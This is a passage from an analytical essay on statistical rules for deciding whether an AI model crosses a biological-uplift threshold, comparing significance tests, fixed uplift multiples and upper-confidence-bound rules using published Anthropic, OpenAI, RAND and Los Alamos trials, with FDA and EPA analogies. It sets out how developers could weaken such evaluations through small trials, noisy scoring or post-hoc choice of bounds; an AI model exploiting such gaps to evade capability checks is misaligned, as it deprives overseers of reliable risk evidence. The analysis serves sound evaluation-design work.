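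The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It still makes better use of the data than the test on the main outcome. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely. Whether the trial excludes an uplift as large as Anthropic's 2.8× depends on how one uses the upper bound. A developer who checked only whether the main outcome's p-value, 0.759, was below 0.05 would not take any of this into account.

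### How the rule rewards small trials

If Active Site had recruited a tenth as many people, the verdict would almost certainly have been the same, and the developer would have saved most of the cost of the trial. A company that hopes not to declare a crossing therefore has a reason to run a smaller trial, which costs less and is less likely to produce a statistically significant difference.

The table below assumes that 20% of novices succeed without the model and compares a model that has no effect on their success rate with one that raises it to 60%. The figures for groups of four, five and ten are exact for a one-sided Fisher's test at the 5% level, and those for 35 use the standard approximation.

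| People per group | Chance of declaring a crossing if the model does nothing | Chance of missing a true uplift of 3× |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 58% |
| 35 | up to 5% | about 5% |

Some real trials match the top rows of this table. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot that the company ran in 2024 with eight people, some using a version of Claude and some using only the internet. Assuming two groups of four and a pass/fail outcome, the result would have been significant only if everyone with Claude succeeded and everyone without it failed. A single success in the internet group would have ruled out significance, however capable the model was. Everyone, including the internet group, did surprisingly well on the basic tasks.

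Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift in the eight-person pilot, but wrote that the pilot did not provide strong evidence either way and went on to co-sponsor a larger study. That was the right response to such a small sample. A developer who strictly followed the significance rule would have recorded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed a three-day procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet, a measured uplift of 3× (p = 0.26). After everyone who failed was allowed a second try, the totals were four and three, or about 1.3×. The researchers called their results consistent with uplift and asked for more participants. With so few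 participants, the results are also consistent with a wide range of other effects, including no uplift.

A company testing a new drug cannot sell it without a significant result, so it has good reason to recruit enough patients and measure outcomes precisely. By contrast, a company testing its own model for dangerous uplift would usually prefer a null result, which gives it a reason to run a weaker trial. It could recruit few people, choose a task so hard that hardly anyone finishes, use a noisy scoring method, or test dozens of outcomes and correct for all of them. Each of these makes a significant difference less likely without making the model any safer, and a company that runs no trial can never find one.

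OpenAI limited its trial to 100 people because of cost and time, and because every participant in such a trial learns something about creating biological threats. These are respectable reasons, but under the significance rule, a small trial makes a company less likely to have to declare a real crossing, whether it kept the trial small for reasons like these or to avoid a declaration.

Null results from underpowered trials also distort the record of how uplift has changed over time. RAND's 2023 trial found no significant effect, while in Anthropic's more recent planning trials, participants with Claude scored much higher than the control group. Anthropic's article attributes the change to better models. Models did improve a great deal in those two years, but RAND's trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect, so its result does not show that there was no uplift in 2023.

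### Large trials and trivial effects

With enough participants, the rule leads to the opposite error, because the test compares the difference with zero and even a trivial improvement will eventually be significant. This is a problem even in trials of realistic size. Suppose the minimum effect of concern is 3×, 20% of novices succeed unaided, and the model's true uplift is 1.5×, so declaring a crossing would be a false alarm. By the standard approximation, the chance of a false alarm is about 25% with 35 people per group, 41% with 75, and 88% with 300.

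Testing at the 5% level limits false positives only for models that provide no uplift at all, and few capable models are likely to provide none. A model that can explain a protocol and answer questions about it will probably help novices at least slightly with most technical tasks. Under this rule, whether such a model is declared to have crossed the threshold depends heavily on the size of the trial, because a larger trial is more likely to find a slight uplift statistically significant. A developer that runs a large, careful trial is therefore more likely to have to apply safeguards the model does not need.

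### Requiring adequate power

Defenders of the rule can answer that these complaints are about badly sized trials. If every developer had to show in advance that its trial had, say, 95% power to detect the minimum effect of concern, a null result would be informative. This is a good reply. The requirement would also remove much of the incentive to run small trials, and it would have disqualified every trial in this history except perhaps Active Site's.

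It removes one of the rule's attractions, because the developer now has to decide how much uplift is dangerous. The developer would then still test the data against zero rather than against that amount.

A power calculation also depends on a guess about how the control group will perform, and in the Active Site trial that guess was far off. The trial was planned to have 90% power to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, an uplift of 2.15×. At the control rate the researchers observed, its power to detect the same ratio was only about 45%, even by the approximation used for planning. Reaching 90% would have taken about 275 people per group instead of 75. A regulator that required adequate power would have approved this trial, but eight weeks later it would have turned out to be underpowered. The developer would then have had a null result, and under the rule it still would not have declared a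 crossing.

Adequate power also doesn't prevent false alarms when the true effect is above zero but below the minimum effect. In the example with 35 people per group, which has 95% power for an uplift of 3×, a model with a true uplift of 2× would trigger a declaration about 57% of the time. A smaller trial would reduce that figure, but it would also miss more models with an uplift of 3× or more.

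The rule also gives the same verdict for null results that differ widely. Suppose two trials each have 35 people per group and seven successes in the control group. Seven people with the model succeed in the first trial and 13 in the second, where the measured uplift is 1.9× with a p-value of about 0.09. Neither result is significant, so the developer declares no crossing in either case. Yet the upper 95% confidence bound (one-sided, by a standard approximation) is about 2.2× in the first trial and 3.6× in the second. The second trial has therefore not ruled out the tripling it was designed to detect. The true control success rate could be nearer 12% than the 20% the developer assumed, and the 37% success rate observed with the model is about three times 12%.

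## Declaring a crossing when measured uplift reaches a set multiple

A developer who looked at the size of the measured uplift would treat those two null results differently. Under the point-estimate rule, the developer fixes a multiple before the trial, divides the model group's average score or success rate by the control group's, and declares a crossing if the ratio is at least that multiple, regardless of the p-value or confidence interval.

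### The case for the rule

Company policies are about how much a model helps, and this rule compares that amount directly with a limit. A model that raises the success rate from 20% to 21% is far below a limit of 3×, even if the effect is statistically significant in a large trial. A small trial can lead to a declaration without a statistically significant result. With five people per group, three successes against one give a measured uplift of 3×, but the groups must differ by at least four successes to reach significance on Fisher's test.

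Outsiders can also check the verdict by dividing one published number by another. In the Active Site trial, the cell culture result was significant under one standard test but not another, while the measured uplift was 1.25× regardless of the test.

A developer that publishes the multiple in advance cannot quietly change it after a disappointing result. This protection works only if the developer also specifies the outcome, grading rubric and control group in advance, since each can change the ratio.

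### Anthropic's planning trials of 2025

Anthropic is the main example of a developer that has published a multiple and has a trial to compare with it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their thresholds only in words.

In February 2025, Anthropic reported two trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with outside participants from the company Sepal and one with its own employees. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In May, Anthropic reported a similar trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with outside participants in groups of 8 to 10. The two models shared a control group, so an unusually weak or strong control group would have distorted both models' uplift ratios in the same direction.

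| Model | Participants | Internet only | With the model | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Outside | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1× |
| Claude Opus 4 | Outside | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |

Anthropic does not explain the ± figures where it reports the scores. They could be standard deviations or standard errors (which measure uncertainty in the average). Anthropic also gives no group sizes for the February trials.

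Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold and that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for ASL-3. Opus 4's measured uplift of 2.53× was also below 2.8×, the highest uplift Anthropic had called acceptable in its threat analysis. A developer who applied that limit mechanically would have judged Opus 4 to be below the threshold, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

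That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. If one of the ten control participants had scored zero instead of 25%, the group's average would have fallen from 25% to 22.5% and the ratio would have risen to 2.8×.

Anthropic became cautious before measured uplift reached 2.8×. It treated about 2.1× as safely below the threshold and 2.53× as too close, so its working limit was somewhere between the two, unless other evidence decided the matter, such as the report from Deloitte's biosecurity specialists that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process. A developer who intends to act on near misses should publish the margin in advance, so that outsiders can check the decision as well as the uplift ratio.

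The trials also tested slightly different models from the ones Anthropic released. The company did not repeat the February trials on the final Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instead used automated tests to show that the earlier version was comparable. For Sonnet 4, it acknowledged that the version in the trial was probably less capable, which would make 1.70× an underestimate.

Averages can also hide unusually high scores. In February, one employee with the model scored 91%, while that group averaged 57%. The ± figures for the groups with the model were more than twice those for the control groups, which may mean that some people benefited much more than others. If attackers are likely to be unusually persistent or skilled with AI, the highest scores could be a better guide to risk than the average. However, even the best plan contained critical mistakes, so a score of 91% did not mean the attack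 was workable.

### What happened to the multiple in later system cards

In November 2025, Anthropic used a multiple again, in a trial of Claude Opus 4.5 for the next threshold up, ASL-4, which covers help to state weapons programmes. Experts with PhD-level training wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic pre-registered two results that would count as an important signal: an uplift of more than 2× in average scores, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 in the group with the model.

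The measured uplift was 1.97×, and the average number of critical failures was 5.8. Participants with the model scored 66.8% on average, which implies a control average of about 34%. They needed an average of about 67.8% to reach 2×. The group had ten people, so one of them scoring ten percentage points higher would have raised the average enough to reach 2×.

Opus 4.5 came proportionally much closer to its limit than Opus 4 had in May, yet Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the ASL-4 threshold, though ruling this out was less clear than Anthropic would have liked. A reader who knew only the measured uplifts and the limits would have expected the opposite pair of verdicts, but the two decisions are not strictly inconsistent. Anthropic described the November limits as highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and the average protocol had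 nearly six.

The result also depended on the choice of control group. In an earlier Anthropic trial of this kind, with Opus 4, participants had two days instead of four, and the implied control average was about 27%. Against that control group, Opus 4.5's uplift would have been about 2.4×, well over the limit. Anthropic was right to use the control group that had the same four days, but a rule that specified only "more than 2×" would have allowed either one.

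By April 2026, Anthropic had stopped using a multiple. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, it asked PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. It would have considered the result notable if the group with the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18, but that group averaged 4.3.

It would have been notable under the November criteria, since 4.3 is below 4.5. Uplift might also have exceeded the old multiple of 2×. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, average scores ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% for runs by the model alone, a ratio of about 2.5×. People using the model would have passed 2× if they averaged above 54%. That seems likely, because even the lowest-scoring run by the model alone did at least as well as the typical participant.

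Anthropic had warned in November that it might revise its limits, and there is a reasonable case for the stricter one. If each of the 18 possible failures occurred independently 25% of the time, fewer than 1% of protocols would avoid them all. At 10%, about 15% would. The April limit is therefore much closer to the point at which some protocols might work. Still, a limit fixed before one trial does not bind the developer in the next, and Anthropic changed this one after a result that fell just short of it and before a result that would have met the old limit.

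A count of critical failures avoids the ceiling on percentage scores and does not depend on a noisy control-group average. However, it measures how well people do with the model rather than how much the model helped them. If experts could get below 1.8 failures with the internet alone, a developer using this trigger would attribute to the model skills the participants already had.

The averages in these trials are also noisy. Participants using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than the 5.6 the April card gives for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain some of the gap. With ten people in each group, chance could explain it too.

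Another trial in the same card had a different kind of trigger. Ten participants used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have considered it notable if graders had judged even one plan both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, with results distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan qualified. The chance of meeting such a trigger rises with the number of participants. If each had a 5% chance of producing a qualifying plan, the chance of at least one would be about 40% with ten participants and 79% with 30.

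In June 2026, Anthropic described several small trials of Claude Mythos 5 but gave no numerical uplift trigger for any of them. In one, seven chemists with PhDs had access to the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported "significant uplift" over the control group but no scores. In another, experts estimated that work two-person teams had completed with the model in 16 hours would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. That estimate could be turned into a multiple, but its baseline would be the experts' judgment rather than a control group's performance.

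In July, Anthropic ran no uplift trials for Claude Opus 5. It said it used only automated tests because the model was no more capable overall in this area than Mythos 5.

None of these later trials measured uplift for novices. Anthropic now assumes that its most capable models can significantly help people with basic technical training, and it applies the corresponding safeguards without trying to determine whether they can. For Mythos 5, it said it would need compelling evidence to conclude that the model can't give such help. Under this approach, a novice trial would matter only if it could show that the safeguards were unnecessary, and an uplift multiple measured in a small trial is poor evidence of that.

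Reports differ in how much they disclose about precision. In May 2025, Anthropic gave ± figures but only approximate group sizes. In November it gave scores without group sizes or intervals, and the sizes (ten with the model and eleven without) appeared in the April 2026 card. That card gives exact group sizes for its own virology trial but no intervals in its text.

### Even odds at the threshold

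If a model's true uplift equals the set multiple, the measured uplift will fall below it about half the time. A larger trial does not change this, because it only brings the measured values closer to the multiple on both sides.

The table shows the chance of declaring a crossing under a limit of 3× when 20% of novices succeed without the model. A trial with no successes in the control group counts as a crossing if anyone with the model succeeds. The figures for groups of ten are exact, and the others are approximate.

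| True uplift | 10 per group | 35 per group | 100 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no effect) | 18% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 2× | 38% | 20% | 6% |
| 3× | 57% | 54% | 52% |
| 4× | 74% | 84% | 94% |

A larger trial makes errors rarer when the true uplift is well above or below 3×. This is an improvement on the significance test, under which a larger trial makes false alarms more common for models with a small but real effect. But if 3× is the smallest uplift of concern and the developer also uses it as the cutoff, they will miss a model whose true uplift is exactly 3× almost half the time, however large the trial is.

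This rule also gives developers better incentives, though not good ones. A developer that believes its model is harmless has a reason to run a large trial, because a small one could produce a false alarm. But a developer that suspects its model's true uplift is 4× still has a reason to keep the trial small, because it would avoid a declaration 26% of the time with ten people per group and only 6% with a hundred.

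One remedy is to set the limit below the minimum effect of concern. With ten people per group, lowering the limit from 3× to 2× reduces the chance of missing a true uplift of 3× from 43% to 20%, but it also raises, from 18% to 30%, the chance of declaring a crossing for a model with no effect. Anthropic's figures could be read as an example of this remedy, with 5× as the dangerous level and 2.8× as the limit. To give the same protection, however, a less precise trial should have a larger gap between the two. A gap that is more than enough with a hundred people per group may be far too small with eight. Anthropic published the same 2.8× figure in February and May without tying it to the number of participants.

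### Small control scores and unstable ratios

When few people in the control group succeed, one or two more or fewer successes there can change the ratio substantially. Suppose that each group has a hundred people, and that 12 succeed with the model and 4 without it, an uplift of 3×. Two fewer successes in the control group would raise the ratio to 6×, and two more would lower it to 2×. If the counts had been 72 and 24, the same changes would have moved the ratio only to about 3.3× or 2.8×.

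About half of the 18% false alarm rate for a useless model in the table comes from trials with no successes in the control group.

Average scores are less fragile than counts of successes, but the control group still contributes most of the uncertainty. For Opus 4, the ± figure of 13 points is 52% of the control group's average but only 21% of the model group's. The usual approximation for the variance of a ratio combines the squares of these relative errors, so if the two groups were about the same size, the control group accounted for roughly 86% of the variance.

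A developer who wants a stable ratio should therefore put more people in the control group than in the model group. On these figures, the best split of 20 participants would be about 14 without the model and 6 with it. Anthropic's 2026 trials did the opposite, with 6 people in the control group and 12 using Mythos Preview, and then 3 chemists in the control group and 7 in the model group. That does little harm when the trigger depends only on the model group's critical failures, but it would be a poor design for measuring a multiple.

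The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If Deloitte's rubric had given every plan in the Opus 4 trial an extra ten points for something trivial, the averages would have been 35% and 73%, and the uplift about 2.1×. If it had given every plan ten points fewer, the averages would have been 15% and 53%, and the uplift about 3.5×, well above 2.8×. The difference between the groups would have been 38 points in every case. Deloitte did update its rubric, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured uplift became 1.53×. RAND rated plans from 1 to 9, so the worst possible plan did not score zero, and the ratio of two teams' ratings would have had no clear meaning.

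### Equal verdicts from unequal evidence

A limit of 2.8× leads to quite different conclusions from a significance test when applied to the other published trials. In the Los Alamos pilot, the 3× uplift measured on the first attempt would have led to a declaration based on two extra successes, and the second attempts would have reversed it. The 4× uplift that Marcus picked out of OpenAI's trial would also have crossed the limit, though neither result was statistically significant.

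The Opus 4 trial's difference of 38 points would be significant on a one-sided t-test, a standard comparison of averages, whether the ± figures are standard deviations, standard errors or 95% intervals. The trial is therefore better evidence that the model helped than either of the results that would have crossed the limit, but its measured uplift was below 2.8×.

The Active Site trial had about 15 times as many participants per group as the Los Alamos pilot, and its measured uplift of 0.79× would not have led to a declaration. That verdict is consistent with the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42×, which was also far below the 2.8× limit. A developer would still need to say beforehand which estimate counted, because the pooled estimate would have crossed a limit of 1.4× and the measured uplift would not.

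Suppose two developers each measure 2× uplift against a limit of 3×. One ran the invented trial with ten people per group, where the upper confidence bound was 8.6×. The other found the same success rates with a thousand people per group, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.7× to 2.3×. Neither declares a crossing under the point-estimate rule, although only the second has good evidence that its model's uplift is below 3×.

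## Declaring a crossing unless the upper confidence bound is below the threshold

Under the upper-bound rule, a developer calculates a confidence interval for the uplift ratio and declares a crossing unless the interval's upper end is below the minimum effect of concern. If that minimum is 3×, the earlier developer with ten people per group must declare a crossing, while the one with a thousand per group clears the model.

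The measured uplift affects the decision only through the upper confidence bound. A small trial can lead to a declaration even if it finds no difference between the groups, and a model can be cleared after a large trial that finds a statistically significant uplift of 1.5×.

### The same rule as a non-inferiority test

Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The upper-bound rule is a test of this kind, with the minimum effect of concern as the margin. The developer starts from the hypothesis that true uplift is at least that large and has to disprove it.

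The usual calculation works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio can fall only to zero but can rise without limit, while its logarithm varies more symmetrically. If *a* of *n* people succeed with the model and *c* of *m* succeed without it, the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*c* − 1/*m*). With four successes out of ten against two out of ten, and a margin of 3×, the test goes as follows:

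1. The starting hypothesis is that the true uplift ratio is 3× or more.
2. The measured ratio is 2×, which has a logarithm of 0.69. The standard error is √(1/4 − 1/10 + 1/2 − 1/10), or 0.74.
3. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the measured value is 0.41 below the margin, or 0.55 standard errors.
4. To reject the hypothesis, the developer needs a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, which would occur by chance only 2.5% of the time if true uplift were exactly 3×. The gap is too small, so the hypothesis stands and the developer declares a crossing.

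Adding 1.96 standard errors to 0.69 gives about 2.15, which converts back from logarithms to 8.6×, the upper end of the 95% interval. This bound is below 3× exactly when the measured value is more than 1.96 standard errors below the margin, so the interval and the test always lead to the same decision. With a thousand people per group and the same success rates, the standard error is a tenth as large. The measured value is then 5.5 standard errors below the margin, and the developer can reject the hypothesis.

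A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, but this rule uses only the upper end. A developer could therefore use a one-sided 95% bound, which lowers the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 1.645 and raises the chance of missing a crossing from 2.5% to 5% when the true uplift is exactly at the threshold. In the ten-person trial, the one-sided bound is 6.8×.

### Who has to prove what

A significance test starts from the assumption that the model gives novices no uplift, so after an uninformative trial the developer declares no crossing. The upper-bound rule assumes the model is dangerous until a trial shows otherwise, so the same result leads the developer to declare one. A developer who runs no trial has no upper bound and must also apply the safeguards.

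Anthropic's 2025 policy placed the same burden of proof on the developer, since the higher standard applied until the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The upper-bound rule defines "sufficiently far" by requiring the data to exclude the minimum effect of concern at a confidence level the developer chose beforehand.

The table shows the chance of declaring a crossing with a margin of 3× and a one-sided 95% bound when 20% of novices succeed unaided. The figures for ten people per group come from counting every possible result, with half a success added to each group when either group has no successes. The other figures use the normal approximation.

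| True uplift | 10 per group | 35 per group | 100 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no effect) | 71% | 26% | 1% |
| 2× | 86% | 73% | 47% |
| 3× | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 4× | 97% | 99% | over 99% |

A developer who believes its model is harmless now has a strong reason to recruit more people, since going from ten to a hundred per group cuts the false alarm risk from 71% to 1%. A developer who suspects that true uplift is 3× or more gains almost nothing from keeping the trial small. The miss rate with ten people per group is 7%, slightly above the intended 5% because the log approximation is rough at that size. Under the measured-multiple rule, this developer would avoid a declaration almost half the time at a true uplift of 3×.

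A developer still has some incentive to weaken the test under this rule. It could argue for a generous margin or pick an outcome on which the model does badly. It could also skip the trial and accept the safeguards, which would be reasonable if it expected the upper bound to reach the threshold anyway.

### Intervals for Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic reported average scores for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 but no confidence interval for either uplift ratio. The intervals calculated here depend on three assumptions: each group had nine people (Anthropic gives a range of 8 to 10), each person's score was independent of the others, and the log of the ratio is approximately normally distributed.

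The largest uncertainty is the meaning of the "±" figures. If the 13 in "25% ± 13%" is a standard deviation, it measures the spread of individual scores, and the standard error of the average is 13/√9, or about 4.3 points. If it is the half-width of a 95% interval, the standard error is 13/1.96, or about 6.6 points.

For average scores, the standard error of the log ratio is √((*s*₁/*x*₁)² + (*s*₀/*x*₀)²), where *x*₁ and *x*₀ are the averages with and without the model and *s*₁ and *s*₀ are their standard errors. On the standard-deviation reading, the standard error of Opus 4's log ratio is √((4.33/63)² + (4.33/25)²), or 0.186. Multiplying by 1.96 and exponentiating gives a factor of 1.44. The interval runs from 2.53/1.44 to 2.53 × 1.44, or about 1.8× to 3.6×.

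| Model | Meaning of "±" | Measured uplift | 95% interval | One-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Standard deviation | 2.53× | 1.8–3.6× | 3.4× |
| Opus 4 | 95% half-width | 2.53× | 1.4–4.4× | 4.0× |
| Sonnet 4 | Standard deviation | 1.70× | 1.2–2.5× | 2.3× |
| Sonnet 4 | 95% half-width | 1.70× | 0.9–3.0× | 2.77× |

On either reading, the upper end of Opus 4's 95% confidence interval is above 2.8×, the highest uplift Anthropic had called acceptable. This agrees with Anthropic's conclusion that it could not rule out ASL-3 for the model. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar. The upper end of its interval is below 2.8× if the figures are standard deviations, but about 3.04× if they are half-widths. Whether Sonnet 4 needs stronger safeguards under this rule therefore depends on a symbol that the results table does not define.

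If the figures were standard errors, the upper bounds would be about 7.6× for Opus 4 and 5.3× for Sonnet 4, and both models would fail. These bounds, like the 4.4× in the table, are above 4×, the highest uplift the trial could have measured. The log formula does not account for the ceiling on scores, so a developer who wanted to report the bound itself would need a method that does.

The verdicts don't depend much on the assumed group size. On the standard-deviation reading, Opus 4's bound falls from 3.7× with eight people per group to 3.6× with ten, and Sonnet 4's falls from 2.5× to 2.4×. Replacing 1.96 with 2.12, a common adjustment for samples this small, raises the nine-person bounds to about 3.8× and 2.6×.

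Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be below the threshold after measuring uplift of about 2.1× in each of two trials. Assuming nine people per group (Anthropic gave no group sizes) and the standard-deviation reading, the upper bounds are about 3.0× for the outside participants and 2.9× for the employees, so either trial alone would lead to a declared crossing under this rule. Combining the trials, on the assumption that true uplift was the same in both, would lower the bound to about 2.7×, just below the threshold.

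### When the method changes the verdict

The Active Site trial has complete counts, so its figures are unambiguous. Four people completed the core tasks with the models and five without them. Hong and colleagues reported a 95% interval with an upper end of 2.62×, so this rule would not declare a crossing at a threshold of 2.8×. The log formula puts the upper end at 2.83×, so with that interval the rule would declare one.

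Hong and colleagues used the Koopman score method. For each possible ratio, it finds the success rates with that ratio that best fit the data, then tests whether the observed counts would be too unlikely if those rates were true. The interval contains every ratio that passes this test. The log formula instead estimates the standard error once, from the observed counts, and assumes a bell-shaped distribution around the measured value. That assumption is unreliable with only nine successes, and the score method is usually more accurate.

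The result is fragile even with the better method. If a fifth person in the model group had succeeded, the upper bound would have risen to about 3.1× by the score method and 3.3× by the log formula, both above the 2.8× limit. If the models had no effect and 6.6% of people succeeded in both groups, a trial of this size would put the upper bound below 2.8× only about 40% of the time, by the log approximation. The models cleared the limit here because the model group happened to do slightly worse than the control group.

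A developer who required the upper bound for every task to be below the threshold would also have reached a different conclusion, because the upper bounds for virus production and RNA measurement were 3.29× and 4.43×.

The choice between one-sided and two-sided bounds matters just as much. With a one-sided 95% bound, the upper bound for the Active Site result is about 2.2× or 2.3×, depending on the method, and both are below the 2.8× threshold. Sonnet 4's upper bound also falls below the threshold on the half-width reading, dropping from 3.04× to 2.77×. Both choices are valid, but they allow different miss rates. A developer who chose after seeing the data could therefore clear a model by changing the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645. To prevent this, the developer should register the confidence level, type of bound and formula in advance, along with the margin and main outcome.

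### How many people it takes to clear a harmless model

Under this rule, unlike the others, a small trial makes a declaration likely whatever the model can do. The Los Alamos pilot had five people per group, too few for any realistic result to avoid a declaration. The log formula gives an upper bound of about 20× for the first attempts and still about 3.1× after the second attempts.

A developer can work out in advance the sample size it needs. Suppose it uses a margin of 2.8× and a one-sided 95% bound, and wants an 80% chance of clearing a model with no effect. For such a model, the measured log ratio will be less than 0.84 standard errors above zero 80% of the time. Adding the 1.645 standard errors for the bound gives about 2.49, so 2.49 standard errors must not exceed the natural logarithm of 2.8, which is 1.03.

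If a share *p* of each group succeeds and each group has *n* people, the standard error is √(2(1 − *p*)/(*np*)). Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (2.49/1.03)² × 2(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The approximation gives about 35 people per group when 25% of novices succeed, and about 165 when 6.6% succeed, as in Active Site's control group. Counting every possible result at these sizes puts the chance of clearing the model at about 77% in both cases, so the approximation slightly overstates this chance. Both designs would produce about 20 successes in total. The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of successes, so harder tasks need more participants.

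A model with no effect is the easiest kind to clear. The next table shows how many people per group a developer would need for an 80% chance of clearing such a model, and how many for one whose true uplift is 1.42×, Active Site's pooled estimate.

| True uplift | Unaided success rate | One-sided 95% bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 25% | 35 | 45 |
| 1× | 6.6% | 165 | 210 |
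| 1.42× | 25% | 65 | 82 |
| 1.42× | 6.6% | 320 | 406 |

A developer testing a model with an uplift of 1.42× on a task as hard as Active Site's would need 640 people in total, about four times as many as Active Site recruited.

Graded plans need fewer people than pass/fail outcomes because each person contributes more information. On the standard-deviation reading of Anthropic's figures, about nine people per group would give an 80% chance of clearing a model with a true uplift of 1.7×. But if the true uplift is close to the margin, no affordable trial would be large enough. A model with a true uplift of 2.53× would need roughly 190 people per group, so Anthropic could not realistically have changed its decision on Opus 4 by recruiting more people.

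If nobody succeeds in either group, the ratio of their success rates has no usable upper bound, so the developer has to declare a crossing however many people took part. But if a hundred people with the model all failed, their true success rate would be below about 3% with 95% confidence. A developer could use that bound if it had stated its threshold as a difference in success rates. For tasks that almost nobody completes, developers should set such a threshold in advance instead of relying on the ratio alone.

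### Heart risk and diabetes drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied an upper-bound rule to the safety of drugs for type 2 diabetes. People with the disease often die of heart disease, so a drug that controlled their blood sugar but caused heart attacks could do more harm than good. The FDA's guidance document *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) recommended that drug companies show that a new diabetes drug did not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably.

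The FDA set two limits on the ratio of cardiovascular events (heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths) with the drug to those in a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's two-sided 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. A company whose existing trials could not show this would have to run a large additional safety trial before it applied. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, and the drug's overall benefits justified approval, the company would generally have to run another trial after the drug went on sale to show that the upper end was below 1.3.

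The agency also refused to rely on the bound alone, writing that a measured ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8. The same concern applies to uplift. With enough participants, a developer could measure 2.6×, obtain an upper bound of 2.75× and stay under a limit of 2.8×, even though the model had almost certainly more than doubled novices' performance. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the developer chose the limit. If it chose the limit loosely, it would be sensible to cap the measured value as well.

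Meeting these bounds took a lot of data. If a drug has no effect on heart risk and the two groups are the same size, a company needs about 91 events in total for an 80% chance of excluding 1.8, and about 456 for the same chance of excluding 1.3. If 2% of patients had an event each year, excluding 1.3 would require almost 23,000 patient-years of observation. The FDA advised companies to include older and sicker patients, who have more events, and to run trials for longer than the usual three to six months, such as two years. A developer designing an uplift trial makes a similar choice when it picks a task that enough people can finish.

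In October 2018, the FDA asked an advisory committee to discuss the two bounds. By then companies had completed many trials, and none had found an increase in ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow). Some drugs had reduced cardiovascular risk. According to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, a trade report, the FDA had therefore approved drugs including Jardiance and Victoza for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death.

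The FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance in March 2020. Its draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), dropped the two general bounds and set minimum amounts of experience with each drug, such as 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials and 1,500 patients treated for at least a year. The FDA kept the underlying method for specific safety concerns. If there is one before approval, a company may still have to collect enough events to exclude a meaningful degree of risk.

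The FDA relaxed its upper-bound rule because a decade of expensive trials run under it found no drug that caused the suspected harm. Critics could reasonably cite those trials as an argument against the rule, but nobody knew the results beforehand. AI developers would have weaker grounds for relaxing such a rule. A new model is usually more capable than the last one, so a long run of cleared models would be poor evidence that the next is safe.

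### Wastewater and the reversed hypothesis

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed its starting hypothesis for much the same reason that an AI developer might. Laboratories test wastewater for toxicity by exposing small organisms, such as water fleas or minnows, to it and comparing their survival, growth or reproduction with a control group's. The traditional method started from the hypothesis that the water was harmless. Regulators limited false alarms to 5% but did not control the rate of misses, so a laboratory with noisy results was more likely to pass toxic water.

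The EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) offers regulators a test that reverses the usual hypotheses. A water sample counts as toxic unless the data show that organisms exposed to it did better than a fixed fraction of the control group's result. That fraction is 75% in chronic toxicity tests, which include effects on growth and reproduction, and 80% in acute toxicity tests, which measure deaths.

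In an invented example, ten water fleas in clean water produce an average of 20 young each, and ten in diluted wastewater produce an average of 17. The wastewater appears to reduce reproduction by 15%, which is less than the 25% that the EPA treats as unacceptable. The table shows what the reversal does by applying both tests to these averages, with a low and a high spread between individual fleas. The reversed test uses the 20% miss rate that the EPA recommends for this species.

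| Standard deviation in each group | Traditional test at the 5% level | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 young | Toxic | Not toxic |
| 7 young | Not toxic | Toxic |

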